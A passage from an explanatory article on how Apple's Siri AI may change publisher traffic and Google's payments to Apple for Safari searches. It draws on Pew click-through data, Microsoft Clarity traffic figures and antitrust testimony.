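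A Pew Research Center study followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries more often for searches that a short answer can settle.

Pew also found that people clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. This figure may be more relevant to Siri AI, because its answer has no page of ordinary results underneath. But Google users who wanted a source could choose one from those results, so some who ignored the summary's links might have used them if there had been no others.

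The effect on publishers depends mostly on what people would have done without Siri AI. Someone who asks it a question while driving would probably not have read an article at that moment, so no publisher loses a visit. Someone who types a question into Spotlight on a Mac instead of opening Safari might otherwise have clicked on a search result. Voice requests may therefore harm publishers less than Google's summaries do, and typed requests could harm them more.

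Visits from AI services were growing quickly before Siri AI, but from a small base. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* covers more than 1,200 publisher and news sites over eight months. Visits from AI services rose by 155.6 percent but still made up less than 1 percent of the total. Visits from search engines to the same sites rose by 24 percent, so Ziff Davis's losses may not be typical, although the two sets of figures may cover different periods.

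### Google's payments for Safari searches

Apple also has revenue at stake, because the roughly $20 billion a year it gets from Google depends on how much people search in Safari. A witness in the US antitrust case against Google disclosed that Apple received 36 percent of the advertising revenue from those searches. If people ask Siri AI instead, Google shows them fewer advertisements and pays Apple less. Losing searches that bring in 5 percent of that revenue would cost Apple about $1 billion a year, as much as it reportedly pays for Google's help with its models.

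How much Google actually loses depends on which searches move to Siri AI. Google earns little when someone asks how old an actor is and much more when someone is choosing an office chair, and Lara's test shows that Siri AI answers shopping questions too.

Safari searches may have been falling before Siri AI existed. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in May 2025 that they had dropped the previous month for the first time, which he attributed to people using AI. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple's devices. In December 2025 the judge in the antitrust case against Google limited its default-search contracts to one year. If that limit survives the appeals, Google can offer Apple less at each renewal when Safari brings it fewer searches. As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have reported a change in Google's payments to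 Apple because of Siri AI.
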